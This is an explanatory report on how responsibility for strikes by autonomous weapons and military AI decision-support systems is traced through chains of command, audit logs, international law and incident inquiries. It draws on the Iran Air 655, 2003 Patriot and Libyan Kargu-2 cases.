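# Chains of command, audit trails and incident investigation for autonomous weapons and military AI decision support

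## How responsibility for a strike is meant to be traced

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, forbids attacks on civilians and requires states to investigate suspected violations and punish the serious ones. To do this, investigators must be able to trace a strike to the people responsible for it. This is harder now that armed forces use software to find and rank targets and some weapons select their targets without human involvement.

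Three safeguards are supposed to keep responsibility for a strike traceable. A chain of command is the line of superiors who pass down authority to use force and to whom subordinates answer. An audit trail combines human records with logs, which are a system's time-stamped records of its inputs, outputs, settings and user actions, so that an outsider can reconstruct how people reached a decision. An incident investigation examines a harmful event to prevent a repeat, discipline or prosecute people, or inform the public. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats all three as relevant both to weapons that act alone and to software that only advises.

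### One strike, two kinds of system

Suppose an army destroys three lorries beside a grain store, mistaking them for rocket launchers, and kills eight drivers and loaders. An investigator will want to know who or what first identified the lorries as launchers, from which sensor data, and with which version of the software. She will ask what appeared on the screen and how long anyone looked at it, whether anyone knew that farmers used the yard, who gave the order, and who could have called it off. She also has to find out whether anyone kept the data and whether she may read it.

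Her answers depend on the kind of system. In one version of the story, the army launched a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target, and set it to attack anything resembling a launcher within a stretch of farmland. This is an autonomous weapon system because, once a person has activated it, it selects and engages targets without further human action. Whoever launched it did not know which vehicles it would strike, or when. An autonomous weapon need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

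In the other version, software compared drone footage with earlier launch sites and put the yard at the top of a list. An officer approved the strike and a pilot carried it out. This software is a decision-support system, which gathers, ranks or recommends information or targets while a person decides. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) divides such systems into tools that process intelligence and tools that nominate targets, because each raises different problems.

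An autonomous munition that misidentifies a lorry will hit it unless something intervenes, whereas a wrong entry on a decision-support system's target list does harm only when a person believes it and acts on it.

They also fail at different points of the targeting process, which runs from intelligence through target nomination, review and approval to the strike and its assessment. Military doctrines divide it in various ways, and Blanchard and Bruun condense them into four phases:

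1. Commanders set the goals.
2. Staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack.
3. Forces carry out the mission.
4. Staff assess the result.

In practice the phases overlap, and later ones can return to earlier ones. An autonomous weapon operates in phase 3. Decision support can be used in phases 2, 3 and 4, but its use in phase 1 is still mostly an aspiration. So if software advised on the lorries, the mistake may have been made weeks before the strike, and the investigator has to look back that far.

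The line between autonomous weapons and decision support is not firm. The American Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages targets by itself. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, can also blur the line. According to Blanchard and Bruun, an officer who approves every recommendation in seconds because of this bias has effectively turned an advisory tool into an autonomous weapon. An investigator therefore can't rely much on how the manual classifies the system, and needs to know which mode it was in and what the operator did with the time available.

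### How the safeguards depend on each other

Tracing responsibility for a strike requires records, an inquiry and a clear chain of command. Without records, the inquiry into the lorries depends on memory. If the officer remembers approving "a launcher site" and the analyst remembers voicing a doubt, the investigator has no way to decide between their accounts. Without an inquiry, even complete logs sit unused on a server until someone overwrites them. If the chain of command is missing or unclear, the investigator may still learn exactly what went wrong, for instance that the software mistook rolled tarpaulins for launch tubes and that nobody had tested it on farm vehicles. But if three offices each believed that the testing was another's job, nobody is answerable for the failure.

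Traceability, which links the safeguards, is the ability to follow an outcome back to the data, system version and people that produced it. *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (Boulanin and Bo, 2023) emphasizes tracing the people who developed the system as well as those who used it. Because the force under suspicion usually holds the records, it matters whether they are tamper-evident, meaning that an outsider can detect later changes even if nothing prevents them.

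Machine-learning software derives its own rules from examples, so even a complete log can record its inputs and outputs without showing why one led to the other. An investigator might never learn why the program scored a lorry as a launcher. Tracing the strike to people is often easier than explaining the algorithm, because the investigator can still learn who chose the program, who tested it, who set its threshold and who acted on the score.

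### Who can be liable

International law has two main routes to liability, one for states and one for individuals. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) examines both.

State responsibility follows articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Lawyers widely take them to reflect customary international law, though they do not bind as a treaty. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Fault has to be proved only if the obligation requires it. Soldiers' conduct is attributable to the state, but a private software developer's conduct is attributable only if the developer worked on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the conduct as its own.

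Even so, it is an open question whether hitting the lorries was a breach. Switzerland argued in 2017 that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including those due to malfunction. The United States argued in 2021 that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". On that view, whether there was a breach depends on how much care people took beforehand to verify the target and spare civilians. Lawyers have not settled how much care is required. One possible standard is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time, which the investigator would again need the records to establish.

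States also have duties that apply before a strike, such as giving commanders legal advisers, training troops in IHL and, for parties to Additional Protocol I, reviewing the legality of new weapons. Breaching one of these duties is itself a violation, but other states rarely pursue such breaches because a skipped weapons review, for example, does not by itself injure another state.

Individual criminal responsibility for a war crime requires human conduct, a material element such as making civilians the object of an attack, a mental element (a guilty mind), and a recognised way of taking part, such as committing, ordering or assisting. The mental element causes the most difficulty, and the two main treaties word it differently. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires that the attacker acted "wilfully". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)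 reads this as covering recklessness, where a person foresees a risk and accepts it, but not ordinary negligence. The Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court, requires that the attacker acted "intentionally", and many scholars conclude that its general rule on intent and knowledge excludes recklessness.

Suppose the commander had read a test report showing that the munition sometimes misidentifies lorries as launchers, and released it over farmland anyway. On the ICRC's reading, he may have committed a war crime under the Protocol, but the International Criminal Court might have to acquit him on the same facts. The Protocol also requires that the attack caused death or injury, and a prosecutor has to prove that link through the workings of the machine. If the commander never opened the test report, he was at most negligent. Neither the Protocol nor the Court's Rome Statute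 makes negligence a war crime, though some states punish it under national criminal law or through military discipline. The law is also unsettled on whether an operator commits a war crime by watching the munition close in on the lorries and not aborting. The negotiators of the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions and dropped it.

Command responsibility seems to offer a way around the problem of intent. It makes superiors criminally liable if they knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I require the parties to a conflict to make commanders prevent war crimes and act against those who commit them. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable if they "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" of the crimes and did not take all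 necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them, or to refer the matter to the authorities. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent. On one view, even a commander who knew of a software update that would make a weapon more accurate but failed to install it could be liable.

Command responsibility requires a subordinate who committed a crime. Some scholars liken an autonomous weapon to a subordinate. Others answer that a machine has no intent, so it cannot commit an offence that a commander could have prevented or punished. States in the Geneva talks have accepted that accountability cannot pass to machines. The second view seems right, but it means that if an operator launched a munition in good faith and it picked the wrong vehicles, there may be no underlying crime for the commander to answer for. The doctrine works best where a human subordinate used the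 system to commit a crime.

Developers are even harder to prosecute. Prosecutors could charge them with aiding a war crime, but the Rome Statute requires that they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Many will also have finished their work before the war began.

### The duty to investigate

Under the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I, states must search for people of any nationality suspected of grave breaches, the class of war crimes that these treaties single out, and must either try them or hand them over to another state. States must suppress other violations through trial, discipline or regulation. The treaties do not specify how to investigate. In 2019 the Geneva Academy, a Swiss centre for humanitarian law, and the ICRC published investigation guidelines by Noam Lubell, Jelena Pejic and Claire Simmons. Bo and colleagues draw on these guidelines for the general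 standards of independence, impartiality, promptness and effectiveness. In an effective inquiry, investigators act in good faith and use all feasible means to establish the facts. The commander on the scene preserves evidence where circumstances allow. That may not be feasible while fighting continues around the grain store, in which case the logs become more important as evidence.

"Investigation" covers several quite different procedures.

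| Inquiry | Purpose | Powers and possible results | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Find out how a system performed after a technical mishap | Technical examination; in the United States it can lead to an accident investigation with witnesses and further tests | State decides |
| Administrative | Establish the facts, including faults in the organisation | Non-judicial measures; referral to criminal investigators | State decides |
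| Criminal | Decide whether the evidence supports a charge against a person | Powers under national criminal or military law; prosecution | State decides, until a case reaches open court |
| International | Establish facts or try cases from outside the state | Depends on states' cooperation, unless the UN Security Council has issued a binding decision | UN commissions usually publish their reports |

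Many armed forces also assess each strike as the last step of the targeting process. They often first learn of a claim of civilian harm through this assessment, which can lead to payments to victims or a criminal case.

The choice of procedure can decide the outcome. A criminal inquiry into the strike on the lorries may close because nobody had the required intent, without addressing the fact that the software had not been trained on farm vehicles. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that lawyers have neglected administrative accountability, which does not require proof of criminal intent and can lead to sanctions for individuals as well as reforms of the organisation. She concedes that it works only if officials are willing to use it.

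Critics whom Bo and colleagues cite fault existing internal inquiries for thin or missing recordings, for favouring military sources over civilian ones, and for treating each event as a one-off and so missing patterns. Others complain that such inquiries too often conclude that the event was a regrettable accident. States need not share details of their procedures and rarely do. They have not yet settled whether outside investigators should get the same access to digital logs as internal ones.

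### The responsibility gap

So far the difficulty has been to find the responsible person and prove the case. A well-known philosophical argument holds that sometimes there is no such person. The responsibility gap is the claim that, for some harms caused by autonomous systems, it would be unfair to hold any human responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the argument in 2004 about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied a version of it to weapons in 2007. In outline:

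1. A person is responsible for a harm only if that person could foresee it and had some control over it.
2. A weapon that selects its own targets in a changing environment will sometimes do harm that nobody could foresee or control.
3. In those cases the programmer, the commander and the operator all lack foresight and control.
4. The machine cannot bear responsibility, since it can neither form a guilty intent nor suffer punishment.
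5. So for those harms nobody is responsible.

Sparrow added the premise that fighting a war justly requires someone who can answer for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. The theory of "normal accidents" supports this step. It holds that complex systems with tightly linked parts will sooner or later have accidents, through combinations of failures that their designers did not anticipate. Some lawyers add that battlefields are so unstructured that autonomous weapons will behave unpredictably however well they are designed. A weapon that keeps learning after launch would be even less predictable, and some states have declared that they will never deploy one. There is disagreement about how unpredictable other autonomous weapons are.

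The usual reply is that the commander who deploys the system is responsible for what it does. Anyone could foresee that a munition searching farmland for launcher-shaped vehicles might hit a lorry, and the commander chose to take that risk, even though nobody could foresee that it would hit these three lorries on that afternoon. Some government representatives whom Bo and colleagues consulted went further and argued that such weapons make responsibility easier to trace, because users set the conditions for an attack in advance and the system carries out their intent.

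The reply is a strong moral argument and closes most of the gap, but it is weaker in court. Choosing to run a risk is recklessness, which the Protocol and the Rome Statute may treat differently. The reply also holds only if the commander knew of the risk or could have known. If the design hid it from every user, he may be blameless, and the question is then whether those who put the weapon into service are responsible. Bo and colleagues doubt whether fielding such a system would be lawful. The reply does not cover a strike that goes wrong in a new way after honest testing and a careful decision to launch, but ordinary weapons have such accidents too, and criminal law does not treat them as crimes.

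The argument is weaker for decision support, since a person did choose the target. The worry is instead that the officer relied on a ranking he had no means of checking. Dorsey and Bo (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that legal scholars have given these systems comparatively little attention.

A second objection to the reply that the commander is responsible is that too many people contribute to a strike, which Blanchard and Bruun call the "many hands problem". People labelled the training images, wrote the code, ran the tests, did the legal review, set the target profile, approved the mission and launched the munition. Each could reasonably assume that those before them had done their work in good faith. Lawyers disagree on how IHL applies here. Some hold that a single person, normally the commander, must make the legal judgements about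 an attack and answer for them. Others regard compliance as a shared exercise across the whole chain, in which case each person's share of a failure may be too small for a criminal charge.

Responsibility can still be traced when many people contributed to a strike, because each contribution was somebody's act on some date. The failure to test the software on farm vehicles lies with the office the army assigned to do it, or with the state if the army assigned nobody. Experts in Bo and colleagues' workshop spoke of states' "meta-responsibility" to set up a proper chain of command and control.

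### What a responsible chain of command would specify

States discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have agreed that people must use them within a responsible chain of human command and control. In 2022 Bo and colleagues found that states had not spelled out what such a chain consists of. They list what is missing:

- who does what, when and where, from design to the strike;
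- where each person's role begins and ends;
- what each person has to know and should reasonably foresee;
- whether final responsibility rests with one person;
- how one person's decisions bind or limit those of the next.

Some government representatives said that every new weapon creates new roles but the command structure stays the same. Others suggested requiring approval from a higher rank for autonomous weapons and including developers in the command structure. The second group has the better case when software determines part of the targeting decision before any soldier handles the weapon, because a chain that begins with the commander then leaves out people whose choices shaped the strike.

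Boulanin and Bo propose adding mechanisms to record decisions in both development and use. They also want states to prohibit technical features that make it impossible to trace the cause of an incident, possibly including machine learning that nobody can explain. If that were included, the ban would cover the machine-learning techniques then in use for target recognition, which by their own account were not explainable. A requirement to record people's decisions would be much easier to meet. In the case of the grain lorries, the record would give a name and a date for the choice of training images, the test results, the legal review, the boundaries of the search area and the order to launch, along with what each person had been told about lorries.

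## Recorded data in two air-defence errors: Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shoot-downs

Air-defence crews relied on computers to track and label aircraft long before the current wave of military AI, and official inquiries have examined some of their worst mistakes. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew mistook it for a fighter. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computers of US Patriot missile batteries labelled a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 as missiles, and the batteries shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen.

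### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The Vincennes was in the Persian Gulf to help protect shipping during the Iran-Iraq War. The ship's Aegis combat system linked a long-range radar to computers that could track many targets at once and show them on the crew's consoles. The crew had to identify the type of each aircraft themselves, because Aegis did not do so.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the American warship USS Stark the year before. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and the crew had intelligence warnings of trouble over the weekend of 4 July. Under standing orders, every aircraft coming from Iran started out as "unknown assumed enemy".

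Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US military's inquiry. His findings and his superiors' comments on them, in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), give this sequence (times in GMT, distances in nautical miles):

- **06:43** The Vincennes opened fire on Iranian small boats, one group of which had shot at her helicopter.
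- **06:47** Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The ship's radar picked it up 47 miles away.
- **06:50** The identification supervisor announced that the aircraft was sending a code that Iranian F-14s used.
- **06:51** The ship told the task force commander that an F-14 was approaching and that she would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. He agreed but told her to warn it first. Around then an officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.
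- **06:52** The aircraft came within 20 miles. Rogers held his fire.
- **06:53:45** At about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, who passed data on the air picture to the officers in charge, began to report that the aircraft was descending.
- **06:54:05** Rogers turned the firing key.
- **06:54:43** The first of two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship.

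Rogers first learned of a possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire, and for most of that time he was directing the gun battle. One gun had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

The captain of the Vincennes asked his superior before firing, but the approval added no independent check. The task force commander was aboard a ship moored in Bahrain, and the link that would have shown him the radar tracks was not working. His only information about the aircraft came by radio from the Vincennes.

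The crew's version of events therefore went up the chain of command first. At 07:19 the Vincennes reported that she had shot down an F-14. A later message repeated that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending, flying at 445 knots and sending a military code. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the public much the same account that day in a television appearance that John Buche, an American diplomat, recalls in ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014). Crowe described a fast, diving aircraft outside the normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted him on all three points.

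### What the tapes recorded

A courier took away the ship's Aegis tapes on 5 July, and a naval laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, signed for them the next day. Its analysts could reconstruct the airliner's position, speed and altitude second by second. They could also identify most of the buttons the console operators had pressed.

According to the tapes, the airliner climbed continuously from take-off until the missile hit it, and was about three miles from the centre of its 20-mile-wide corridor. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries in a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, and flight 655 sent only one code throughout, 6760 in that mode. The crew linked F-14s to code 1100 in Mode II, but Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II equipment.

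The crew's memories of the altitude were quite different:

| Distance from the ship | Altitude that a crew member remembered | Altitude that Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 12,000 feet | 8,400 feet |
| 22 miles | 10,300 feet | 9,200 feet |
| 15 miles | 7,700 feet | 11,000 feet |
| 10 miles | 7,800 feet | 12,950 feet |

The first and last of these memories are from the same man. In his account, the airliner descended 4,200 feet over those 15 miles, but the tapes recorded a climb of 4,550 feet.

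Investigators could compare the tapes with accounts from witnesses elsewhere. The USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had no data tapes, but its crew remembered a climbing aircraft with a Mode III code. Two of them had judged it to be a civilian flight carrying pilgrims and said they told their duty officer. He did not recall hearing this, and no recording showed whose account was right.

The tapes helped explain one false memory. An air controller supervisor recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away. Fogarty matched this to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea. The supervisor had apparently remembered a real reading but placed it at the wrong time.

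The ship's recorded data also showed mistakes that an operator might not have noticed or admitted. The officer coordinating the ship's air defence repeatedly pressed "Engage" at the prompt to select a weapon. Another crew member requested a guidance radar more than twenty times before the system assigned one, because the coordinating officer had not completed the authorisation. Fogarty found the air-defence team experienced and qualified, except for this officer.

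### Two explanations for one false report

The false F-14 code has a fairly good technical explanation. The identification supervisor used a separate IFF display and had to set by hand the distance from which it accepted replies. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, the display kept accepting replies from the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the Mode II reply, and atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had attributed another aircraft's code to flight 655. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, found this plausible but noted that nobody could verify the source of the signal.

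The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the coordinator's own console would have shown the altitude rising. Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. Drawing on their advice, he suggested that the coordinator had become convinced an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief, an error called "scenario fulfillment".

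Fogarty also suggested, more simply, that the coordinator may have called out only distances, which others heard as altitudes, or may have confused the two numbers on his display. Other details in the US Department of Defense report support this. Crist put the reported descent at 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate that results from mistaking miles for thousands of feet. The coordinator remembered a steady 11,000 feet from 15 miles in to 11 miles, then 10,000 feet at 10 miles. Stress may still explain why nobody caught the mistake.

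A recording of his words would have helped decide the matter, but he made the reports on one of the ship's internal voice circuits, which is not on the list of circuits the ship taped that day. The recordings of the radio channels picked up some background noise, including the sound of the missiles leaving the ship.

The Aegis data also had a gap. Analysts could not extract any data from the display system used by Rogers, his air-warfare adviser and the tactical action officer, so the tapes cannot show what those three called up on their screens.

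The lack of data from the senior officers' consoles matters partly because the airliner's track number had changed. Aegis first labelled it 4474 and then adopted 4131, the number the Sides was using. About three minutes later, a British ship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and one operator on the Vincennes briefly called up that track. Fogarty found that the data link had not mixed up the two aircraft. But without the console data, nobody can tell whether a senior officer also looked up the old number.

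The tapes also did not show who had first mentioned an F-14. Several men remembered hearing it from the ship's signals intelligence room, but the operator there denied having reported one. Fogarty thought the first alert had probably come from that room. Crist stressed the operator's denial in his endorsement.

### Whether the errors mattered

Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe, in his own review, thought that neither false report had been critical. He argued that a fighter at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and that the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and did not answer warnings.

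All three men had the same tapes. Crowe's argument is hard to refute because the shrinking distance might have forced Rogers to fire anyway, and Rogers testified that the altitude was one piece of information among many. The tapes could prove that the reports were false, but not how much weight Rogers gave them.

Crist particularly blamed the air-warfare adviser, who told Rogers as fact that the aircraft was diving at the ship. A glance at the adviser's own console would have shown it climbing. He explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. Rogers trusted the adviser in the same way, so two experienced officers accepted one man's mistake without checking it.

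The design of Aegis made the crew's mistakes easier to make, although Fogarty concluded that the system had worked as designed. Early coverage of his inquiry, such as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, contrasted the crew's failure with Aegis's good performance. The large Aegis screens that the senior officers watched could not show altitude. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read a number on a small display, remember it and read it again. Fogarty wanted the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the IFF display follow the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested showing simply whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

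### ICAO's inquiry and the officers

Fogarty did not have the airliner's black box, its wreckage or its passenger list, which Iran was best placed to provide. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, conducted a second inquiry. ICAO later told the International Court of Justice that its Council took up Iran's request in an extraordinary session on 13 and 14 July 1988 and considered the finished report that December. Both governments promised to cooperate, according to *Security Council expresses 'deep distress' at downing of Iranian civilian plane*.

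Iran submitted evidence through ICAO's process, and some of it reached the American inquiry. Fogarty cited Iran's technical report to ICAO for the airliner's take-off and for the control tower's correct reading of code 6760. The report gave him a source outside the US Navy for both facts, which also appeared on the Vincennes' tapes.

ICAO found the pilots properly certificated and qualified, with no sign that they were physically or psychologically unfit (*Excerpts From Report of ICAO Fact-Finding Investigation Pursuant to Decision of ICAO*, 1989). Crowe called the airliner's failure to monitor the distress frequency and answer the warnings "significantly negligent", and ICAO's finding does not refute him, since qualified pilots can miss a call. But Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy during the climb to listen to that frequency, and he found the Navy's warnings ambiguous because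 they did not make clear which aircraft they meant. He could not establish what the pilots had heard because he had no cockpit recording.

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by any naval personnel, but Crist's endorsement reported an administrative censure of one officer. The Secretary of Defense told Crist to withdraw the censure in a memo; the officer's name is redacted from the copy in the US Department of Defense file. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that investigators had faulted an officer named Lustig for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. Crist made the same criticism of the air-warfare adviser. Some of the crew later received medals, and the United States had still not formally apologised thirty years on, as Snopes' *Did the U.S. Navy Shoot Down an Iranian Passenger Jet in 1988* (2018)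 noted.

The inquiry was not very independent. Crist appointed Fogarty, from his own headquarters staff, to investigate forces under Crist's command. Fogarty still contradicted the ship's account and Crowe's first public statement, which would have been much harder without the tapes. Fogarty and his superiors decided in the Navy's favour on questions the tapes could not settle, such as whether Rogers had acted reasonably.

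### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is a ground-based system that uses radar to find incoming missiles or aircraft and fires interceptors at them. In 2003 the coalition sent about 60 Patriot fire units to defend against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The units had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

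The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They queried it by IFF, got no reply and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*, 2003).

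The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the RAF Board of Inquiry's criticism of the classification criteria. They were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

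The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, and a land headquarters in Kuwait held operational command of the US Army's batteries. But the battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so its crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had the voice and data links they lacked. The Board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF reply, if they had had a wider picture of the airspace.

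On 2 April Patriots shot down an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. False tracks had appeared before. In an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a reporter named Riggs, who visited a Patriot command post, described screens showing missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. Once, a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot.

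### What the Patriot inquiries could establish

The RAF's investigators had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. They worked alongside the US Army's investigators, who shared information with them. The RAF's published summary does not mention any recordings from the Patriot's computers. However, the RAF's investigators learned that the battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had worked throughout, and that nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used.

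The Board could not be certain why the Tornado had not replied. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 before the engines started, and there was evidence that the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had not logged a fault. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF query during the mission. It judged a power failure the most likely cause, because some power failures gave the crew no cockpit warning.

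Because the missile unit's log recorded only faults, a blank entry could mean that the Tornado had replied correctly or that nobody had checked it. The commander-in-chief who reviewed the Board's work recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off. He also wanted the cockpit warning to cover every type of failure.

The Board listed problems with the Patriot's criteria, rules of engagement, training, communications and IFF procedures as contributory factors, along with the Tornado's IFF, route planning and aircrew instructions. Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the summary to Parliament, stressed that there was no single cause. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found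 no negligence. The British account is more convincing, since a transponder failure was foreseeable and the classification criteria made it a reason to fire.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war as a whole. According to the board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005), its task force was meant to understand the causes of all the incidents in which coalition forces had fired on each other, but there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

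The task force did identify three broad shortfalls. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems did not share and match their data as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, was poorly suited to the war.

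Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 5,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly half of all missile warnings would have been wrong. Trusting the software makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when most warnings are real and delay is dangerous, but it was a bad rule in Iraq, where friendly flights far outnumbered hostile missiles.

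### How much control to give the crew

The two sets of findings seem to support opposite recommendations. The Vincennes' machine data were correct, and Fogarty thought that relying on them alone might have saved the airliner. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control because the machine had been wrong. The Vincennes' officers believed their colleagues over the data, which is the opposite of the over-reliance on machine advice that psychologists have studied in experiments.

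In both cases the person deciding needed a second source of information and someone to compare it with the first. Rogers' adviser had a second source on the console in front of him. The battalion's wider picture of the airspace would have given the Patriot crew one. Adding another person to the chain of command does not help if that person hears only the previous person's conclusion, as the task force commander in Bahrain did.

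The crew of the Sides also tracked the airliner on radar, and their captain judged that it was not a threat. His decision was easier because his ship was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not heading towards it. Still, his judgement suggests that someone with time to examine the data available that morning could have seen that the airliner was not a threat.

Much less information is also public about the Patriot cases. The US government released Fogarty's findings on Iran Air 655 with a minute-by-minute timeline and a list of more than 300 exhibits, although censors removed most names and some passages. The British published a six-page summary with five of the Board's twelve recommendations and, at both families' request, released nothing further. The Defense Science Board's full report is secret, and its public summary has three pages of text.

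An appendix to that summary lists the briefings the task force received. One dealt with the data sources available for the friendly-fire incidents, and another with a "Ban on Data In and Out of Theater". Only the titles are public, so outsiders cannot tell what the batteries recorded, what the ban covered or whether it kept evidence from the investigators.

The published findings on the Patriots do not identify who was responsible for the most important decisions. The crew that shot down the Tornado followed their rules, but the classification criteria were broad enough to include a descending Tornado, and the battery was put into operation before its communications equipment arrived. The British summary treats both decisions as contributory factors without naming the offices that made them.

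## The Kargu-2 drone in Libya: an investigation without logs

The UN experts who reported on drone attacks in Libya's civil war had no data comparable to the computer tapes Fogarty used to check the Vincennes crew's memories. In March 2021 they wrote that forces fighting for Libya's government had used "lethal autonomous weapons systems" against retreating troops in 2020, and named a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, as an example. News outlets asked whether a machine had autonomously killed people for the first time, but nobody has published evidence that settles the question.

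The Kargu-2 is a four-rotor loitering munition made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. It dives at its target and sets off an explosive charge close to it. The American broadcaster KPBS (2021) reported that it can operate autonomously or manually.

### What the UN panel reported

In April 2019 armed groups loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord (GNA). Turkey sent military advisers to the GNA and supplied it with weapons despite a UN arms embargo. The GNA began an offensive on 27 March 2020 and had pushed Haftar's forces away from Tripoli by early June.

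The Panel of Experts investigates breaches of the embargo for the UN Security Council. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), UN document S/2021/229, has 548 pages, but only a few sentences describe how the GNA's side used the Kargu-2. They make three claims:

- Combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", among which the Panel counted the Kargu-2, hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops, as did other loitering munitions.
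- Someone had programmed the autonomous systems "to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The Panel called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".
- Combat drones and autonomous systems continually harassed the retreating troops, and together they were highly effective against Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems.

The word "or" in the first claim leaves open which weapon hit which convoy. The second claim describes what the munitions could do without a data link, but an operator may still use one. The Panel gave no date, place or number of munitions for any Kargu-2 attack. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed or wounded anyone, or that a particular one had attacked in autonomous mode.

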